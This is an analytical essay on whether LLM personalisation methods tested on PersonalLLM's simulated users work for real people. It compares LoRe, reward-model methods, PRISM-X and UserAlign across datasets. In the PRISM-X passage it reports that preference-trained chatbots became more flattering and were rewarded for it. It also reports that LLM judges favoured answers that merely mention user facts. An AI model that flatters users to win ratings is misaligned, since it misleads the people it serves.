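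If each person's own weights predicted their choices best, the fitted weights would show what a realistic population looks like. Most of PersonalLLM's simulated users follow one reward model closely, but real people might spread their weight over several and differ only slightly from the average. The results so far favour the second possibility, since modelling shared tastes improved predictions but modelling personal ones didn't.

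Personal weights have improved predictions much more for simulated users than for real people. When Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on PersonalLLM's users with α at 0.001, personal weights raised accuracy from the global model's 86.4 per cent to 93.8 per cent. No gain of that size over a global model has held up on PRISM or Community Alignment. PersonalLLM's users are also easier to predict because they never contradict themselves and the pairs contrast their best response with their worst. But the difference is large enough to suggest that testing on them makes a chatbot seem able to learn more about someone from a few choices than it really can.

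If a person's own weights predicted their choices no better than a stranger's weights did, the cause could be the ten base models, the weighted sum or the inconsistency of people's choices. Asking some participants to judge the same pairs twice would help to separate these causes. If people repeated their choices much more reliably than the shared weights could predict them, some consistent preferences would remain unexplained, and the researcher could try other base functions or a non-linear rule on the same data. If people were barely consistent on the pairs where participants disagreed with each other, no set of personal weights could predict those choices well.

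## Whether results on simulated users carry over to people

Personal weights have improved predictions far more for simulated users than for real people. This is consistent with Zollo and colleagues' defense of PersonalLLM, which compares it to ImageNet and requires only that progress on the simulation leads to progress on real applications.

### What the defence requires

In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) make a similar case for synthetic data. They cite Krisztian Balog and ChengXiang Zhai, who argue that an imperfect simulation of users can still provide insights that help researchers develop better algorithms.

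Whether that is true of a particular simulation depends on how methods rank. Let $S_m$ be method $m$'s score on simulated users and $H_m$ its score with people:

$$H_m = a + b\,S_m + e_m$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ are the same for every method, and $e_m$ is whatever makes method $m$ do better or worse with people than its simulated score would suggest. If people are harder to predict than simulated users, $a$ is low. If every gain shrinks, $b$ is small. Neither affects the ranking as long as $b$ is positive. Method 1 beats method 2 with people when

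$$b\,(S_1 - S_2) > e_2 - e_1$$

Suppose one method scores 88 on simulated users and another scores 80. If $b$ is 0.3, the eight-point lead shrinks to 2.4 points, and a method-specific difference of three points in favour of the second method would reverse the ranking. A developer also has to decide whether to personalise at all, so the comparison should include a method that treats everybody alike.

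Checking whether a personalisation result carries over to people means asking many of them to judge new responses, which is the expense that PersonalLLM's simulated users are meant to avoid. Results on ImageNet are easier to check, because a vision researcher can photograph more dogs and see which program names the breeds correctly.

### PersonalLLM's own experiments

In their first experiment, Zollo and colleagues gave each of 1,000 simulated users a new prompt and a history of five similar ones. They put one, three or five examples from the history into the prompt of Llama 3 8B, a small chatbot, and scored its answer with the user's weighted sum. The examples showed the user's favourite response to each earlier prompt, the least favourite, both, or the least favourite mislabelled as the favourite.

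Favourites alone worked best, but every version, including the mislabelled one, beat giving no examples. Zollo and colleagues suggest that this is because all eight chatbots that wrote the examples were stronger than Llama 3 8B, so even a response the user disliked could help it write a better answer. Still, least favourites worked better when they were labelled correctly.

The benefit of copying a stronger writer should carry over to people, because it doesn't depend on who the user is. For the same reason, it is weak evidence of personalisation. Zollo and colleagues didn't show the chatbot a stranger's favourites, which would also have been good answers from strong chatbots. The personal part of the gain would be the difference between the gain from a user's own favourites and the gain from a stranger's.

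In the second experiment, Zollo and colleagues searched 10,000 earlier users for ones similar to the newcomer, which worked slightly better than using the newcomer's own history. To compare users, they turned each response into an embedding, subtracted the least favourite's embedding from the favourite's, and averaged the differences over a user's history. The resulting direction roughly represents the user's taste, and users are similar if their directions are close. Using these differences worked better than using favourites or least favourites alone.

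But the search also had an advantage unrelated to taste. The newcomer's own history was five random prompts, possibly unrelated to the new question. The 20 similar users had 1,000 examples between them, and the chatbot received the three whose prompts were closest to the new question. Some of the small gain could therefore come from more relevant examples. Repeating the search with 20 randomly chosen earlier users would show how much. Similarity probably contributed something, because the three ways of comparing users didn't work equally well, even though each drew on a pool of 1,000 examples.

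### When the method and the users share a formula

Bose and colleagues' method, LoRe, assumes that people choose by the same kind of weighted sum of reward functions that defines PersonalLLM's users. Testing LoRe on these simulated users can show how well it learns the functions and estimates the weights from limited data, but not whether real people choose this way, because every simulated user does.

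This circularity can reverse the ranking of two methods. Suppose one method models a user's taste as a weighted sum of ten scores, and a more flexible one adds the squares and products of those scores, so it estimates 65 weights per user instead of ten. As a crude rule, let a method's error be its number of weights divided by the number of the user's choices it is fitted to, plus 0.2 if it can't represent the user's taste. Suppose also that the flexible method can represent real people's tastes and the weighted sum can't.

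| Choices per user | Weighted sum, simulated users | Weighted sum, people | Flexible method, either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 275 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.07 |

In this invented example, the weighted sum wins on simulated users with any amount of data, but with people it wins only up to 275 choices. The example illustrates why circularity matters less when data are scarce, as they are for most new users. With few choices to learn from, a simple method can beat a more realistic one even if its assumption is wrong.

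PersonalLLM also draws each user's weights independently of the prompts, so a prompt gives no information about the preferences of the user who sent it. Real people choose what to ask, and someone who asks how to pray for a sick parent has already indicated something about the answer they want. A single model trained on everybody's choices can learn to respond accordingly without knowing who is asking. It can't do this with simulated users, so it looks worse in simulation than it would in practice.

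### Eight methods on three datasets

Dong and colleagues tested for this kind of dependence on the data by running the same eight methods on three datasets. The first is a version of PersonalLLM with eight users who each follow a single reward model instead of a mixture. The second, Personalized Soups, has artificial users with opposed preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. The third contains the choices of five real people, the annotators who had compared the most pairs of summaries of Reddit posts.

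| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any dissent | Pairs with at least 30% dissenting | Each user's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | 8 | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| Reddit summaries | 5 | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| Personalized Soups | 6 | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |

Dong and colleagues consider the levels of disagreement in PersonalLLM and the Reddit summaries closer to real life than the near-total disagreement in Personalized Soups. PersonalLLM's users disagree on more pairs than the Reddit annotators do, partly because a group of eight is more likely to include a dissenter than a group of five, but they are less often closely divided. On 71 per cent of PersonalLLM's pairs, only one or two of the eight users dissent.

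One user is responsible for much of this. It agrees with the majority on 33 per cent of pairs and disagrees on the other 67 per cent, which make up about three quarters of all contested pairs. A user whose preferences were unrelated to everyone else's would agree with the majority about half the time, so this one must tend to prefer what the others dislike. Dong and colleagues don't identify the reward model behind it, but a model whose scores have the wrong sign would behave like this, and PKU-Alignment's cost model is the most likely candidate. Reversing this user's choices would raise its agreement with the majority to 67 per cent.

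Some of the disagreement among the Reddit annotators must come from inconsistency. If all five had the same taste but each made a mistake on 13 per cent of pairs, at least one would dissent on about half of the pairs, close to the 49 per cent in the table. But they would split three to two on only about 13 per cent, half as often as they did. So the annotators probably do differ in taste, though less than their raw disagreement would imply. Nobody knows how consistent they were. Dong and colleagues doubt that human consistency exceeds about 0.9 on a scale where the two artificial datasets score a perfect 1 by construction.

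The next table shows how accurately each method predicted users' choices when trained on the largest dataset size tested (100,000 comparisons for PersonalLLM, 35,000 for the Reddit summaries and 50,000 for Personalized Soups).

| Method | How it treats users | PersonalLLM | Reddit summaries | Personalized Soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised reward model | Learns a vector for each user and a model they share | 88% | 68% | 86% |
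| Individual reward models | Trains a separate model for each user | 86% | 62% | 80% |
| Group Preference Optimization | Learns to predict a user from a few example choices | 81% | 59% | 51% |
| Global reward model | Trains one model on everybody's choices | 74% | 64% | 49% |
| Variational Preference Learning (VPL) | Summarises a user's choices as a list of numbers | 74% | 64% | 62% |
| Conditional reward model | Adds the user's ID to the prompt | 72% | 61% | 50% |
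| Existing reward model | Uses it without further training | 62% | 65% | 51% |
| Retrieval | Shows a language model three similar past choices | 51% | 49% | 48% |

The personalised reward model came first and retrieval last on all three datasets, so a developer who chose the top method on PersonalLLM would have chosen the method that also did best on the human data. This is the best evidence for the ImageNet defence.

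The ranking of methods on PersonalLLM mostly did not carry over to the Reddit summaries. Excluding the global reward model and VPL, which tied on both datasets, 17 of the remaining 27 pairs of methods rank in the same order, but 13 of those 17 involve the best or the worst method. Among the other six methods, the rankings agree on only four of 14 pairs, fewer than a random ordering would produce on average. PersonalLLM and Personalized Soups agree on 22 of the 26 pairs that are not tied on either dataset, so PersonalLLM's ranking is closer to that of the other artificial dataset than to that of the human one.

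Many of the gaps on the Reddit summaries are only a point or two, and chance could account for some of the reversals. The change in the size of the gains is harder to attribute to chance. On PersonalLLM, individual reward models beat the global one by 12 points, but on the Reddit summaries they lost to it by two. Group Preference Optimization went from seven points ahead of the global model to five behind. Even the winner's lead fell from 14 points to four.

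These experiments also use far more data than ordinary users would supply. With 100,000 comparisons divided among eight users, each has 12,500. Dong and colleagues therefore separately tested new users with only 30, 100 or 300 comparisons. Group Preference Optimization reached 83 per cent with 30 comparisons and 85 per cent with 100, as good as a separate model trained on the full data. Applying the reward model of the most similar existing user gave 73 to 75 per cent, about the same as the global model's 74.

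Group Preference Optimization's result is impressive, but the test was run only on PersonalLLM. On the human data, where the method had thousands of comparisons per annotator, it predicted choices worse than every other method except retrieval. Its success with new simulated users is therefore weak evidence that 30 comparisons would be enough for a real person.

### Minorities

Dong and colleagues count a user as a minority if the user agrees with the majority less than half the time. PersonalLLM has one such user, who agrees with the majority 33 per cent of the time. The global model predicted 35 per cent of this user's choices correctly, and an individual model predicted 71 per cent. The personalised reward model did best overall but predicted only 57 per cent of this user's choices, so a model with a high average can still do poorly for an unusual user.

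Zhao, Ni and colleagues reported a gain for simulated minorities in *PAFO*, but it may depend on the same unusual reward model. If that model has a sign error, the methods have learned to correct for it, which is a technical achievement but has little to do with fairness to people.

None of the five Reddit annotators would count as a minority, since each agreed with the majority at least 81 per cent of the time. But five people paid to judge summaries by the same instructions are unlikely to include a minority. A fairer test would need people with unusual but stable tastes, and prompts where those tastes matter. It would also have to distinguish these people from careless annotators, who also agree less often with the majority.

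### Safety and reasoning

Dong and colleagues also warn that adapting a reward model to individual users can lower its performance on tests of safety and reasoning by up to 20 per cent, which they call a "personalization tax". They started from a reward model that did well on RewardBench, trained it further on each dataset, and tested it on RewardBench again.

| Further training on | Safety, global model | Safety, individual models | Reasoning, global model | Reasoning, individual models |
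|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 92% | 92% | 84% | 84% |
| PersonalLLM | 83% | 88% | 75% | 83% |
| Reddit summaries | 87% | 93% | 83% | 84% |
| Personalized Soups | 70% | 82% | 58% | 77% |

Training on the artificial users' choices made the models worse at both safety and reasoning, but the global model lost more than the individual models in every case, so personalisation can't be the main cause. Conflicting labels are a more likely explanation. When users contradict one another, a single model has to fit all their labels, which may disturb what it had learned before, whereas an individual model gets consistent labels. On Personalized Soups, a conditional model, which receives the user's ID but predicted no better than chance, fell to 70 per cent for safety and 54 per cent for reasoning, much like the global model.

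Individual models trained on the human annotators' choices didn't show the loss found with simulated users. But this was the only human dataset in the comparison, and choices between summaries of Reddit posts are unlikely to teach a model anything dangerous. People who want a chatbot to flatter them or help with something harmful could still cause a loss that these experiments wouldn't detect.

### The same people, real and simulated

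The personalised reward model that won Dong and colleagues' comparison has a close relative in PRISM-X. Kirk and colleagues used the same general approach, learning a vector for each user together with a shared model, but they trained a chatbot to write answers instead of a reward model to predict choices. They trained it on the ratings that PRISM's participants had given in 2023. The 530 participants who returned, from 52 countries, then talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which:

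- **Personalised:** Llama 3.1 8B, trained on PRISM with a vector for each participant.
- **Pooled:** the same model, trained on PRISM without knowing who had given each rating.
- **Generic:** the same model with no training on PRISM.
- **Prompted:** a Llama model whose instructions included the participant's demographics, with or without a summary of their past preferences.

| Chatbot | Chosen after the first response | Rating out of 100, relative to generic | Weekly price, relative to generic |
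|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

The price is the most a participant said they would pay for a weekly subscription. Three quarters of the gain in rating came from training on everybody's preferences, and only 1.5 points came from knowing which person held which preferences. The benefit of knowing this was statistically significant for the ratings, borderline for the choice after the first response, and not significant when participants ranked the chatbots after full conversations.

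Part of the gain came from longer responses. The opening responses of the two chatbots trained on PRISM averaged about 355 characters, against 306 for the generic chatbot and 262 for the prompted one. Every extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by about 1.6. After adjustment for length, the personalised chatbot still had an advantage over the generic one, while the pooled chatbot's advantage shrank more. The personal vectors may therefore capture more than a preference for longer answers. Both trained chatbots also became more flattering, which participants rewarded.

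Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled chatbot may already have been partly personalized, because participants tend to return to the same subjects and the chatbot could learn what people who ask about a subject usually want. PersonalLLM's simulated users can't reproduce this effect, because their preferences are unrelated to their prompts.

Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, using the participant's PRISM profile. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's four real conversations and ranked the chatbots. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking the chatbots.

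| Who ranked the chatbots | Pairs ordered as the participant ordered them | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reading the real conversations | 61% | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 56% | 32.3% |
| The participant's own ratings | about 79% | 68.8% |
| Random guess | 50% | 25% |

The first column converts Kendall correlations of 0.22, 0.11 and 0.57. The participants' own figures compare the scores they gave the chatbots with how they ranked them in the same session. These figures don't measure whether people would give the same answers a month later, and a retest would probably give a lower ceiling.

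Averaged over all participants, GPT-4o did much better. The chatbots' overall popularity among the simulated users correlated with their popularity among people at 0.98 or higher. A simulator can achieve this without knowing anything about individuals. One that picked chatbots at random, in the proportions that people did after the first response, would recover the overall ranking perfectly but match a given participant's favourite only 26 per cent of the time. One that always picked the personalised chatbot would be right about a third of the time, which is as often as GPT-4o was right after holding its own conversations.

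The version that read the real conversations also reversed the top two chatbots, ranking the one with pooled training above the personalised one. The gap was small, and with people it was barely detectable. But researchers working on personalisation most need a simulation to get this comparison right because, unlike the larger gaps, it depends on individual tastes.

Weighted reward models may not share GPT-4o's faults. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the chatbot listed first as the best 45 per cent of the time and the one listed last 7 per cent of the time. People showed only a slight preference for the last position. A PersonalLLM user scores each response separately, so the order makes no difference. But a PersonalLLM user can't hold a conversation, and GPT-4o's conversations affected the result. Its simulated participants were more polished and far more agreeable than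 the real ones, kept to a narrower range of topics, and drew more flattering and more opinionated answers from the same chatbots.

The PRISM-X data would allow a direct test of PersonalLLM's method. A researcher could score the four opening responses in each trial with the ten reward models, draw a simulated population, and check whether the simulated users rank the chatbots in the same order as the participants did.

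### Other tests with people

Even the assumption that personalising an answer improves it can fail when people are the judges. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, extracted facts about real users, such as being a Java developer, from their conversations with chatbots. Three annotators decided which facts were relevant to a new prompt. Five language models then each wrote one answer using those facts and one without them. The annotators compared the two and rated 54.6 per cent of the personalised answers no better than the generic ones.

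Language models acting as judges all gave the personalised answers higher ratings than people did. Some seemed to reward an answer just for mentioning a fact about the user ("Given your interest in machine learning ..."), though such mentions made almost no difference to the human ratings. The models that mentioned these facts most often in their own answers also tended to reward them most as judges. This is another kind of circularity, because a developer who used the same model to write and to judge would measure an improvement that people wouldn't notice. With only five models, the pattern is suggestive at best.

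Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on the human ratings. Their correlation with people's judgements was only about 0.3, but the annotators' own ratings correlated with one another at just 0.325. The annotators were also judging on behalf of strangers, and the person who asked for the Java advice might have rated the answers differently. The study is therefore better evidence against automated judges than against personalisation.

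The annotators for Personalized RewardBench were much more positive about answers written to suit a user. But Ma and colleagues asked them whether an answer met a user's known requirements, while Zhang and colleagues asked which of two answers was better. An answer can fit everything a developer knows about the user without being the one people prefer.

Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, tested a system called MyScholarQA on simulated users and then on real ones. The system reads papers that a researcher has chosen, infers the researcher's interests, suggests ways to tailor a report, and then writes it. They created the simulated users by grouping computer-science papers by first author. A language model given a simulated user's profile picked the system's personalised suggestions over generic ones more than 90 per cent of the time. In a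 small trial of an early version with five people, participants liked about 60 per cent of both the personalised and the generic suggestions, though all five preferred the personalised reports.

Twenty-one researchers then used the system in 90-minute interviews. They were satisfied with 73 per cent of what it produced, so the good results on simulated users were at least partly right. But their complaints revealed nine common kinds of error that none of the automated measures had detected. For example, the system took a claim from one paper and applied it to all of a researcher's work, or suggested changes so specific that the report would have left out useful material. After identifying these errors, Balepur and colleagues asked four language models to predict which outputs the users had disliked. None did significantly better than always giving the most common answer.

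That experience is also relevant to PersonalLLM. Several of these errors occur only when a system tries to personalise, and they were probably absent from a general reward model's training data. A chatbot that wrongly assumed its user was a beginner might annoy a real expert, but PersonalLLM's simulated users have no level of expertise to misjudge.

The most favourable result comes from a method that relies little on the simulation. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban et al., 2025) presents UserAlign, which generates a pool of 20 answers (or 40 images) to a user's request and finds the user's favourite by having them choose between two at a time. It represents the user's taste as a list of weights on features of the answers. After each choice, it discards every list of weights that would have predicted the opposite choice. It then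 pairs the answer that currently looks best with the one that could still beat it by the largest margin, and stops when no other answer could beat the favourite by much.

Pădurean and colleagues report that this works for both simulated and real users after a few comparisons. Their simulated users include personas played by GPT-4o-mini, such as a 36-year-old who grew up with classic adventure games. Like LoRe, UserAlign assumes a weighted sum. It also falsely assumes that people never contradict themselves, so one careless choice can make it discard the user's true weights. If no list of weights is consistent with every choice, it uses the list that fits best.

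This method may carry over to people better than others because it doesn't learn anything from a simulated population. It starts from scratch with each user, and the weights only have to pick out one good answer from a small pool for a single request. If the simulated users are unrealistic, a developer may misjudge how many comparisons people will need, but the system's first question won't be based on false assumptions about people. However, the method can't use data from earlier users to help a new one, which is the purpose of PersonalLLM's large simulated populations.
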